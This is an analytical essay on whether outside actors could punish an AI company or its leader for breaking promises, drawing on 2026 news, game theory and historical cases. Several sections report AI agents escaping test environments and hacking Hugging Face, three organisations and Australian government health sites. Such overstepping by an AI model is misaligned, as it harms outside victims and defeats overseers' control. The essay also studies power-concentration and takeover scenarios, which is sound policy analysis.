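Some rivals have more leverage because they are also suppliers. The prospectus Anthropic published in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, lists Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Broadcom as companies whose computing infrastructure the company relies on, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Anthropic warned investors that the big cloud companies also sell competing models and could favour those models in pricing or in access to computing capacity.

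Rivals may matter most because they give other people leverage over a leader. A customer, ministry or engineer can credibly threaten to leave only if there is somewhere else to go. This leverage would last through transformative AI as long as the leading companies stayed close to one another. If one pulled well ahead, its rivals could all survive and still be of little use to anyone who wanted to leave it.

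### The home state

A company's home government can sue it, tax it, cancel its contracts, restrict its exports, refuse visas to its staff and arrest its executives. Several American authorities used some of these powers in late 2026, after AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped their test environments that summer. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, OpenAI revealed in July that its models had hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. Although these were accidents rather than deliberate defections, the response to them shows what governments can do.

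In October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, sent OpenAI and Anthropic 50-page demands for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. On 26 October, the day Anthropic began pitching its shares to investors, the FTC also demanded testimony from its executives. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to its models. A demand for documents isn't a penalty, and up to that point the companies had only had to spend lawyers' time and disclose information. The agency can also sue over unfair or deceptive practices. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, suggested in September that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in security tests go on to hack someone, according to The News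 International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*.

Lawsuits by the states may cost more. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October for breaking consumer protection laws, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. That case was still new in December, but an older one suggests the possible scale. In August, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to settle a suit by Republican and Democratic states over teenagers' addiction to social media, according to Daily Sabah's *Remarkable grilling*. That is roughly 9 per cent of Meta's 2025 sales of about $200 billion.

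The Senate inquiry into OpenAI had less force. Senator Josh Hawley gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack, and called it reckless that testing had continued after the company detected the behaviour (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). Other senators asked separate questions (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*). Senators can demand documents, compel testimony and damage a company's standing, but they can't fine it. The direct burden on OpenAI was the work of answering. The pressure could grow after 3 January 2027, when the Democrats take control of both houses and gain the power to issue subpoenas (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*).

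The White House has relied on agreement instead. On 3 December it met six companies that had signed its voluntary accord on AI, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to aim for a board committee to review their compliance by the end of January. The accord has no penalties, but audits could reveal a secret defection.

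The government imposed some of its harshest commercial measures on Anthropic, which had refused to relax its own limits. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, citing Politico, reports that the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use its tools in certain offensive operations. The Commerce Department lifted export restrictions on two of Anthropic's models in late June, after months of dispute. Anthropic now warns investors that its views on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). The home state has leverage over an AI company, but if it uses that leverage against whoever displeases it, a leader learns to please the government rather than to keep its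 promises to the public.

### Foreign states

A foreign government usually can't arrest an American chief executive, but it can fine the company or shut it out of a market. The European Union has the clearest powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them, and fine their makers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*).

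The Commission began using them slowly. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about the escaped agents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press and that companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, and the Commission had imposed no sanction by early December, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December or January.

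The EU may also face a legal fight over whether the AI Act applies, since some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market. An EU official told reporters that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing but would if a model got out and affected the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

Even the maximum fine is modest, at 3 per cent of a year's sales, or about eleven days' worth. If a new model would raise a company's sales by a fifth, and skipping safety tests let the company release it 55 days earlier, the extra sales would cover the fine. If the Commission fined such companies only half the time, 27 days would be enough on average. These figures overstate the company's gain because they count sales, not profit. Restricting access to the EU market would be a much larger threat. A company that made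 a fifth of its sales there would lose sales worth nearly seven times the maximum fine if it were shut out for a year.

Australia had fewer powers to use. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent collecting public health data got into three government websites and opened private files of general data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It adds that the agent had broken no existing law. OpenAI noticed only in August, and told the government in September through a public email inbox. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met Sam Altman a week before the notice arrived. The police did not open an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the hack minor.

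The breach caused OpenAI some embarrassment. At a hearing in October the company admitted that its first responses "fell short", and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated its apology, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reported that the parliamentary committee wanted independent experts inside leading AI companies, and early access to new models for security agencies as a condition of training models in Australia. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate review, which include considering compulsory incident reports and options for a new offence of failing to prevent harm by AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). A defector in 2028 might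 therefore face penalties that OpenAI escaped.

A middle power's leverage comes mainly from its market and its sites for data centres. Transformative AI would probably weaken the leverage from its market. If AI became essential to growth, a country that blocked the best models would fall behind its neighbours, while the company selling them might lose little, especially if it earned most of its income by using the AI itself. Sytsma's simulations support this, since keeping a leader's AI out of third countries almost never stopped a runaway lead once AI was improving itself.

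### Companies pay more often than their leaders

Most of these sanctions fall on a firm, but a person decides whether to defect. A chief executive who owned 2 per cent of a company would bear about $20 million of a $1 billion fine, which would hurt but still leave them rich. The loss that others impose on a defector, L in the earlier model, is therefore much smaller for the leader than for the company.

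Regulators have struggled before to punish a company's leader as well as the company. In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion for breaking an earlier privacy settlement. It didn't fine Mark Zuckerberg, but it required him to certify the company's compliance from then on, with penalties for a false certificate. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement, partly because they thought it was too lenient towards the company's executives.

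Leaders have more to fear from losing their jobs, but they can sometimes get them back. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, resigned in November 2026 after reports of his relationship with a businesswoman whom some accuse of spying for China. Congress was asking at the time how Nvidia's chips had reached China. The board rehired him within weeks. Alabama Public Radio's *Alabama Senator Britt takes part in pointed questioning of Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that it did so at President Trump's insistence. Huang denies giving the woman sensitive information and says he didn't believe she was a spy, according to Scripps News' *Nvidia CEO Huang grilled over security risks involving China and advanced chips*.

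House members still questioned him for twelve hours on 1 December, and senators of both parties publicly attacked his honesty two days later. But he was Nvidia's chief executive when he answered their questions. An AI leader with the same support could lose a job and regain it before the next election.

### Suppliers of chips and money

The best example of a chip supplier's leverage is TSMC's break with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. In 2020 the United States barred chipmakers that used American technology from supplying Huawei without a licence, and TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, stopped making its chips. Huawei's revenue fell by about 29 per cent in 2021. The company survived, but it needed about three years to find a partial substitute, an advanced chip made in China that it used in a phone released in 2023. Because TSMC stopped in response to American rules, the case also shows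 that a supplier's leverage can really belong to a government.

In its prospectus, Anthropic names its dependence on TSMC as a major weakness. Advanced chipmaking is among the hardest industries to copy, so suppliers like TSMC and ASML would probably keep their leverage longer than most partners. A company with much better AI would try to shorten the three years Huawei needed, but it would still have to build the factories and get the machines to work.

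Lenders and insurers also have leverage, because they could in principle demand safety measures as a condition of their business. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80 billion in the first half of 2026 on revenue of more than $16 billion, according to TuttoTech's *Anthropic verso il Nasdaq* (2026). It has promised years of heavy spending on computing and warned that slower growth could make it default on its financing agreements. It also told investors that the insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover it against an AI catastrophe.

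Investors have sometimes pressed an AI company to make changes that its critics opposed. In 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank reserved the right to cut its planned investment in OpenAI from as much as $40 billion to as little as $20 billion if the company did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI had begun as a non-profit, and critics saw the restructuring as a retreat from its founding promises. OpenAI completed it that October, and its non-profit parent kept formal control.

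Automation might strengthen investors at first, because a company that replaces staff with AI needs more data centres and so more capital. Investors would lose leverage once the company could pay for its own growth, and their leverage would fall sharply if its machines could build more machines.

### Employees

Employees can resign, refuse a task, go to the press or organise. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. It dropped that pledge in February 2025, before AI had replaced its engineers. Employees may win a promise when the company needs them, but later lack the strength or the interest to defend it.

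A letter such as *Pacing the Frontier*, which AI employees issued in 2026, matters to a company only to the extent that the people who sign might leave and would be hard to replace. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* notes that Anthropic lists the possible loss of key staff among its risks. The threat of resignations can also help a leader, as in 2023, when most of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit unless the board took Altman back.

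Employees would probably lose their leverage before any other partner does, because AI companies are trying first to automate research and programming, the work of the people best placed to object. Replacing an engineer who resigned over a broken promise could take minutes instead of months. Fewer people would also see what happened inside a laboratory, so regulators, journalists and voters would hear about fewer defections.

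### The public

People can influence a leader as voters, customers, strikers, jurors and neighbours of data centres. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) cited a poll in which 64 per cent of American adults already thought AI was developing too fast.

Opposition to data centres turned some of this feeling into leverage. According to TuttoTech, candidates of both parties had spent more than $35 million by August on campaign advertisements against data centres, and nearly 8 per cent of video advertisements mentioned the subject, up from 1 per cent a year earlier. Daily Sabah reports that some politicians reversed their positions. Anthropic has warned that organised opposition could make computing power harder to obtain, and that its other sites might not make up for the loss of a large one.

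Public anger often hurts companies that did nothing wrong, though. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving any company's AI could bring a backlash against the whole industry. Suppose one of five companies breaks a promise and each loses 2 units in the backlash. The defector bears only 2 of the 10 units lost, and the companies that kept their promises bear the other 8.

A strike can target a particular employer. In 2023 Hollywood's screenwriters stopped work for 148 days and won limits on how studios could use AI to write scripts, partly because the studios needed writers. A strike deprives an employer of work that only the strikers can do, so once AI can do that work, the employer loses almost nothing. Votes depend less directly on labour, so the dispute over the public's future leverage is mostly about whether elections would remain effective.

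### Losing leverage without a single winner

In a shared outcome, three companies and two governments might deter one another very effectively while employees, voters and small countries had no means of hurting any of them. The five would punish a defection that harmed one of the five. But if a company broke a promise to share its wealth with the public, or to keep a dangerous product off the market, the others would not necessarily lose by it, and some might do the same. So even if the reply is right that no one wins outright, most of the promises AI leaders are making now could still go unenforced.

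Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well for two reasons. People have explicit controls over them, such as votes and the choice of what to buy. These systems have also needed people as taxpayers, soldiers, officials, workers and customers. If AI takes over these roles, that need would disappear, and the explicit controls would weaken because they partly depended on it.

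This can happen without anyone planning it. A company that automates early beats one that doesn't, and a government that refuses useful AI falls behind its rivals. Losses in one area then cause losses in another. For example, a company that needs few workers can spend more on lobbying, and a government that collects little tax from workers has less reason to resist that lobbying.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) reach a similar conclusion in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*. The title refers to the resource curse, the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to be badly governed and have poor populations. A ruler who lives on oil revenue can neglect schools and ignore taxpayers. Drago and Laine expect AI to tempt governments and companies to neglect people in the same way, because their income would come from data centres instead of people's work.

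Taxes show how large the change could be. More than four fifths of American federal revenue comes from individual income taxes and payroll taxes, which fall mostly on wages. Suppose a government raises 80 from wages and 20 from companies. If a tenth of workers stopped working in protest, it would lose 8 per cent of its revenue. Now suppose automation doubles its revenue to 200, with 10 from wages and 190 from AI companies. The same protest would cost it 0.5 per cent, while a company that paid a third of the 190 could cost it nearly a third of its revenue by leaving. The government would have much more reason to listen to that company than to the workers.

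Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote Forethought's coup report, accepts that countries like the United States probably wouldn't abolish elections. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, she imagined parties choosing candidates with the help of biased AI from large technology companies. Candidates would compete over the size of state handouts, and people would accept this because they were getting richer. Meanwhile, a small group would decide foreign policy and which AI systems to build. People could still vote, but no candidate would offer to punish the group.

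These arguments rest on reasoning and historical comparison, and nobody has observed an economy that doesn't need workers. The resource curse also has exceptions. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Countries that enter the transition with strong courts, a free press and competitive elections might also stay democratic. But oil never replaced Norway's voters as workers, soldiers or officials, so its institutions haven't had to survive that change.

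Hadshar also considers the objection that almost everyone, including many rich people and most AI companies, would lose if a tiny group gained control, and would therefore stop it. She told Qureshi that they might fail to act together because events could move too fast or other crises might distract them. Some might not notice until too late, and others might accept money to stay quiet. A more hopeful argument is that people who own capital could hire AI as good as anyone else's to look after their interests and so keep roughly the share of power they started with. If that worked, it would protect people with large investments but offer much less to those whose main asset is their ability to work.

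### Governments that depend on the company

Governments would keep their armies and police after automation, but they could come to rely on the company they would need to punish. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence compares the problem to police officers needing cars to catch criminals in cars. Software developers already use AI to find security flaws before attackers do. Auditors may need it to detect AI-assisted fraud, and armies may need it to defend against other armies' AI. If one company's systems became far better than all others, the police and the military would depend entirely on that company. Its chief executive could then be in a strong position against a prosecutor, even without building any secret loyalty into the systems.

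Dependence on a company's AI can weaken a state's leverage over that company in two ways. The state may become unable to act, because its investigators and soldiers use tools that the company can degrade or switch off. Or it may still be able to act but lose too much by doing so. Suppose the company's AI is worth 100 a year to the government and its best rival's is worth 90. If the government shuts the company down and switches to the rival, it loses 10 a year. If the rival's AI is worth only 20, the government loses 80. The company loses the same amount in both cases, but the threat to shut it down is much less believable in the second.

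Seizing the company might not solve the problem. By then its AI systems might be doing most of the research, and officials would have to check that the systems obeyed the government and not the previous owners. The company's own engineers find this difficult, and officials with less expertise would find it harder. A government that couldn't trust the systems might have to switch them off and lose their benefits.

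### What governments can still control

The opposing case starts from the fact that an AI company needs land, electricity, cooling water, chips and buildings, which are all inside some country's borders and hard to hide. Its staff and leaders also live in some country. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, a forum post, argues on these grounds that evading the home state for good would be very hard, and that AI would have to improve extremely fast for a company to manage it. It also suggests that officials wouldn't need to nationalise anything. They could visit a laboratory informally, ask to follow its progress, and mention the laws on exporting military technology. The legal part of the argument is thin, since the author is not a lawyer and took some of the analysis from chatbots, but the claim about physical control is stronger.

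Cutting off a data centre's power requires no advanced AI, at least while people still run the grid. This gives a government very large leverage in the strict sense, because it could take away nearly everything the company has. Landowners, local councils and the countries that make chips have similar but smaller leverage. Workers lose their leverage because AI replaces them directly, and it can do so much sooner than it can replace a power station. A company with its own generators and robot guards would eventually be harder to stop. The argument for government leverage is therefore weaker once a company has built these defences, and it is also weaker if the company's government protects it.

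If several companies offered AI of about the same quality, a government, bank or army could punish one by dropping it, without crippling itself. An official who suspected one company's system could also use another's to examine it. Hadshar wants legislatures, courts and investigative journalists to have access to the best systems too, so that the executive branch isn't the only part of the state able to keep up.

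Planned Obsolescence points out that keeping rivals level leaves each company less time to make its AI safe, and that nobody can set the gap between companies precisely. Hadshar favours having an international body contract with several competing developers, which would at least avoid putting all the work in one institution. Such a body would need leverage over the developers, and governments could obtain it most easily while the companies still depend on outside chips, loans and permits. Australia's parliamentary committee proposed a small step of this kind when it asked the government to require companies training models there to give its security agencies early access.

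## Whether the remaining actors would punish

A government, supplier or rival may be able to hurt an AI leader and still choose not to. In the earlier model of a power grab, r was the probability that the others would punish a defector who had failed to gain control, and most examples set it at one half. For r to be that high, the others must be likely to discover the defection and trace it to the leader, to think punishment is worthwhile, and to turn down whatever the leader offers in return for leniency. If each of these three steps had an independent 70 per cent chance, r would be about 0.34, and a loss of 10 would deter only defections worth less than 3.4. The others also have to act before the leader becomes too strong to hurt.

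### Waiting for somebody else

Punishing a company takes time and money and may mean losing access to its products, while the benefit goes to everyone, including those who did nothing. In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann called this kind of situation the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that several governments would each gain 2 if at least one of them punished a leader, and that any government that punished would lose 1. Each would punish if it were sure that nobody else would, but each would prefer that another government do it.

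If the governments can't coordinate and all act with the same probability, then in equilibrium each is indifferent between acting and waiting. A government that acts always loses 1, and one that waits loses 2 only if nobody else acts, so the chance that none of the others acts must be 0.5. If each of n governments waits with probability q, then qⁿ⁻¹ = 0.5, and the chance that nobody acts is qⁿ.

| Number of governments | Chance that a given one acts | Chance that nobody acts |
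|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 5 | 16% | 42% |
| 20 | 4% | 48% |

In this example, adding governments makes punishment less likely. Real governments can talk to one another, though, and one with much more at stake than the rest will often act alone. Some punishments also take little extra work, such as a demand for documents from a regulator that already employs investigators. Governments can also pay people to help them punish. In large cases, the American Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects.

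Rival companies have a legal reason to hesitate before jointly punishing a leader. According to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, a group of AI users has brought an antitrust suit against four developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, over their public agreement to slow down together. A joint refusal to deal with a rival that broke such an agreement would probably be legally riskier, because American courts have long been suspicious of competitors who agree to shut another company out.

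### Letting the defector buy its way out

The calculations so far leave out a weakness of grim trigger. After A defects, the rule requires both companies to defect forever, which gives them 1 each per round. Both would do better to ignore the defection and go back to cooperating, for 3 each. If A expects this, it can take 5 once and 3 from then on, so the threat doesn't deter it.

Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, studied punishments that the players would not want to cancel. In the prisoner's dilemma, one solution is a round of penance, in which the defector cooperates while the injured company defects. The injured company collects 5 instead of 3 in that round, so it has no reason to forgive early. The defector gains 2 by defecting and loses 3 in the next round, so the threat deters it if 3δ is at least 2. This requires a discount factor δ of at least 0.67,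 compared with 0.5 for grim trigger. Fines and damages also leave the punisher better off for having punished.

A leader with transformative AI could offer a great deal in return for leniency. Suppose a government could impose a loss of 30 on the leader but would lose 3 itself by doing so. Settling would save the two of them 33 in total. If they split the saving equally, the leader pays the government 13.5 for its defection, less than half the threatened loss. The payment also goes to the government that could have punished the leader, and the people harmed by the defection may get none of it.

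A dispute between OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX followed a similar course, although nobody had shown that SpaceX had broken a promise. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would stop supplying its models to the coding tool Cursor, which SpaceX had bought, because it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It proposed a cutoff on 12 November, then postponed it. bdnews24's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the companies announced a new agreement on 2 December. The threat won OpenAI stronger protections over how others could use its models and their outputs, but the tool, renamed Grok Build, kept its access and gained OpenAI's more capable models, which left SpaceX with a better product to sell.

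### Defections that nobody can prove

Some defections will stay secret, and others will do visible damage without a clear cause. AI gives leaders a new excuse, because a system might really have acted against its makers' wishes. When agents got out of their test environments in 2026, the companies described the escapes as accidents. If a leader ordered a similar attack, outsiders would first have to rule out an accident. The Australian government learned about the breach of its health websites only when OpenAI reported it.

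Punishing every incident, whatever its cause, is possible but inefficient. Suppose that a careful company has a 10 per cent chance of an incident each year and a careless one has a 40 per cent chance. If the others impose a loss of 10 after every incident, the careful company expects to lose 1 a year and the careless one 4. The punishment therefore deters carelessness only if being careless saves a company less than 3 a year, and the careful company still expects to lose 1 a year through bad luck. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, found the same difficulty among firms that agree to keep prices high but can't see how much the others are selling. They have to start a price war whenever the price falls far enough, even if nobody has cheated.

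### Punishing a leader who is getting stronger

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why states fight when war is costly and there should usually be a settlement that both sides prefer. One of his explanations is that a state may be unable to commit itself to a settlement. A state that is growing stronger can promise to treat its neighbour well, but both sides know that it will be able to demand more later, so the neighbour may attack while it still has a chance. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell argued that several other causes of war share this mechanism, and that the danger comes from large, rapid shifts in power.

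The speed of the shift matters because the rising side can hand over only a limited amount in advance. Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI company's technology yields benefits worth 1 a year, which have a present value of 10 with a discount factor of 0.9. The government can confront the company at a cost of 1, with a 70 per cent chance of taking over the technology and a 30 per cent chance of getting nothing, so confrontation is worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6.

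If the chance of success will fall to 20 per cent next year, confrontation will then be worth only 1, and the company will have no reason to offer the government more than that. The most it can offer this year is the whole year's benefit, also 1. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, so the government does better to act now. Both sides would prefer a peaceful division that gave the government 6.5 and the company 3.5, but nothing would stop the company from abandoning it a year later. If the chance of success fell only from 70 to 66 per cent, waiting could be worth slightly more than the 6 the government would get by acting now, and the company could offer enough to prevent confrontation. In this example, the company can compensate for a fall of at most about four percentage points a year.

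This gives partners a strong motive to act before a leader is out of reach, which supports the fourth premise, though less than it seems to. A government that acts because a company is about to become too strong will act whether or not the company has kept its promises, so the company gains nothing by keeping them. It would gain more by hiding its progress or hurrying. Early action between nuclear-armed states could also lead to war.

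A government that waits for proof runs the opposite risk, of acting too late. If its chance of success fell by five percentage points a month, a six-month inquiry would cut that chance from 70 to 40 per cent and the value of confrontation from 6 to 3. The European Commission took more than three months after the first disclosures in 2026 to send OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about their escaped agents. That delay did little harm to its bargaining position, but a similar one could be decisive during an intelligence explosion.

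### What medieval merchants needed

People have sometimes enforced good conduct without an army or a strong court. The Maghribi traders were Jewish merchants who did business around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century, and their letters survived in a Cairo synagogue. They sent goods to agents in distant ports, who could easily steal the proceeds. In *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (1993), the economist Avner Greif argues that the merchants hired only members of their own group and refused to hire anyone who had cheated a member. Around 1055, when word spread that an agent in Jerusalem had embezzled a merchant's money, merchants as far away as Sicily stopped using him until he had paid compensation.

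Greif's explanation of why merchants joined a boycott on another merchant's behalf also answers the volunteer's dilemma. An honest agent could expect future work from every member, so he had a lot to lose by stealing. A known cheat expected no such work, so an employer would have had to pay him more to keep him honest. Each merchant therefore had a selfish reason not to hire the cheat.

Merchants at the fairs of Champagne, in northern France, often dealt with strangers they might never meet again. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models how private judges could keep such merchants honest. Before a deal, a merchant pays the judge a small fee to find out whether the other party has any unpaid judgments. Only merchants who enquired can complain if they are cheated, which gives them a reason to pay the fee. If a complaint succeeds, the judge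 awards damages. The judge can't force the cheat to pay, but records any refusal, and later merchants who enquire will avoid the cheat.

A merchant who cheats will pay damages if they are smaller than the value of staying in the market. If trade with the others brings the merchant 1 at each fair and the discount factor is 0.9, staying is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.9), or 9, and the merchant will pay any judgment up to that amount. If the same merchant could earn 0.9 per fair without the others, staying adds only 0.1 per fair and is worth 0.9. The judge has the same records in both cases, but the largest judgment the judge can enforce is ten times smaller in the second.

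Both systems needed shared information about past conduct that was easy to obtain, and continuing trade that the others could withhold. The Maghribi merchants also needed agents they could replace. They could hire another man in Jerusalem who was about as good, but a government that dropped the leading AI company might have to accept much worse technology. A public register of AI incidents and broken promises could supply the information, but it couldn't make the leader depend on the other actors.

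The historical evidence is also disputed. Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie argued in 2012 that the Maghribi traders also used courts, that there is little evidence of a general boycott, and that public officials enforced contracts at the Champagne fairs. Greif has defended his reading. If the critics are right, reputation was backed by some legal enforcement, which makes the medieval cases less relevant to a leader whom courts can't reach.

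### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The board controlled the company on behalf of a non-profit and had a duty to its mission, so it had more formal power over an AI leader than almost anyone has had before or since. Five days later the company announced an agreement for his return.

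Microsoft and OpenAI's employees had more leverage than the board and used it to support Altman. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered to hire him and any staff who followed. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to accept unless the directors resigned, and the board couldn't run the company without them. Many of them liked Altman and also stood to lose money, since the company had been arranging for staff to sell shares at a valuation of around $86 billion.

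The directors also gave almost no details of what Altman had done. Employees, investors and journalists couldn't check the accusation, and most of them sided with the well-known founder. The director Helen Toner said in 2024 that he had withheld information from the board and sometimes lied to it, but by then he had been back for months. Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had voted to dismiss him, lost their seats as part of the agreement for his return, and later directors would know that.

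The case is imperfect evidence about punishing a defector because people disagree about whether Altman defected. A law firm's review found in March 2024 that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety. Altman also made concessions, including returning without a board seat, which he regained only after the review. The staff's behaviour can be read as misplaced loyalty or as a sensible check on a board that hadn't explained itself. Either way, the board's formal right to punish had little effect when other partners took Altman's side.

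### Musk's lawsuit

Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 and gave it $38 million in its early years. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, he claims he gave the money on condition that OpenAI would be open source and remain a non-profit. He sued in 2024, when he already owned a competitor, xAI. On the eve of the trial he dropped his fraud claims, leaving two of his original 26 claims, Fortune (2026) reported.

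After three weeks of evidence, nine jurors in Oakland, California, took about two hours to decide that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted their advisory verdict. The jurors never considered whether OpenAI had broken a promise, because the verdict form told them to stop if they found the claims late, as Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* explains. The cut-off dates for the claims fell between August 2021 and August 2022, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), and the jurors found that any harm to Musk had come earlier. OpenAI became famous after those dates, when it released ChatGPT in November 2022.

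As of December 2026, Musk has won nothing on the promise itself, though the wider dispute isn't over. He said he would appeal, and on 19 May he asked the judge for a separate final judgment so that he could do so at once. As of 10 August, according to Mondaq, she had not granted it and he had not filed an appeal. His claims that deals between OpenAI and Microsoft shut out competitors were still pending, although the judge had doubted them because of the "fierce competition" in AI.

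The judge in the Musk-Altman case had appointed a mediator in July, as NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator* reported. According to MLex (2026), the order covers every claim without a final judgment. Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) described the Oakland case as closed in late November, which fits the claims about OpenAI's founding mission better than the rest of the dispute. Musk's companies also have a separate antitrust case against OpenAI in Texas, over ChatGPT's place on Apple's phones. Apple settled in September, and a trial against OpenAI is due to begin on 15 March 2027.

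Suing exposed Musk to counterclaims as well as legal fees. OpenAI accused him of a long campaign of harassment, and the judge let those claims go ahead, according to PYMNTS's *Judge Lets OpenAI’s Harassment Claims Against Musk Proceed*. His motives were also easy to question because he was a competitor, and OpenAI's lawyer called the suit an attempt to sabotage a rival. Few of the people who might have relied on OpenAI's founding promises had the money, evidence or legal standing to sue.

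The attorneys general of California and Delaware had standing to oppose the restructuring that OpenAI completed in October 2025, but they let it go ahead in return for commitments on safety and on control by the non-profit. A court could still have ordered changes afterwards, but by the time of the trial OpenAI had investors, employees and a charity whose interests depended on the new structure.

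### Agreements made in advance

If punishment after a defection is unreliable, partners might instead bind a leader before anyone knows who will be strongest. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) explains why both sides might want this. Suppose the United States and China each control 10 units of resources and have an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, after which the winner would control 10,000 units and the loser 1. If each values every tenfold increase equally, so that going from 10 to 100 matters as much as going from 100 to 1,000, the gamble is worth the same to each as a guaranteed 100 units. An agreement to divide the resources equally would give each 5,000.

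An equal division becomes less attractive to the stronger side as its chance of winning rises. In this example, a country with more than about a 92 per cent chance prefers to gamble. Some unequal division could still benefit both sides, but the gain from agreeing shrinks.

Keeping the agreement afterwards is harder, since Forethought acknowledges that sanctions wouldn't deter a country that could gain a decisive strategic advantage by breaking its word. One possible support is iterated growth, in which both sides expand in proportion, watch each other, and retaliate against small violations. This can work if each can observe the other's strength, no single violation is decisive, and both care enough about the future. It replaces one large gain from cheating with many small ones. A country might seize 100 units in one move even if cooperation was worth 50 to it, but it would have little reason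 to lose that 50 if it could seize only 5 before the other side responded.

Arms control has used some of these conditions. The SALT and START treaties relied on satellites and inspections, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences so that each side stayed vulnerable. Rivals could similarly keep a means of disabling each other's AI projects, which Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025 under the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. But a country might build up the decisive technology in secret. Short, renewable agreements would limit the harm from a bad bargain, but the stronger side could demand better terms at each renewal, and both sides would have a reason to race for an advantage before each one.

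A second mechanism uses AI to make the parties' commitments binding. Each side could put AI systems in charge of retaliation and design them to respond to a violation even when a human leader would back down. Unlike the Soviet Dead Hand, these systems could match the response to the size of the violation. A country could also install systems that would damage its own assets if it broke the agreement. This would solve the renegotiation problem, provided that the AI leader couldn't switch the systems off and the other side could check what they would do.

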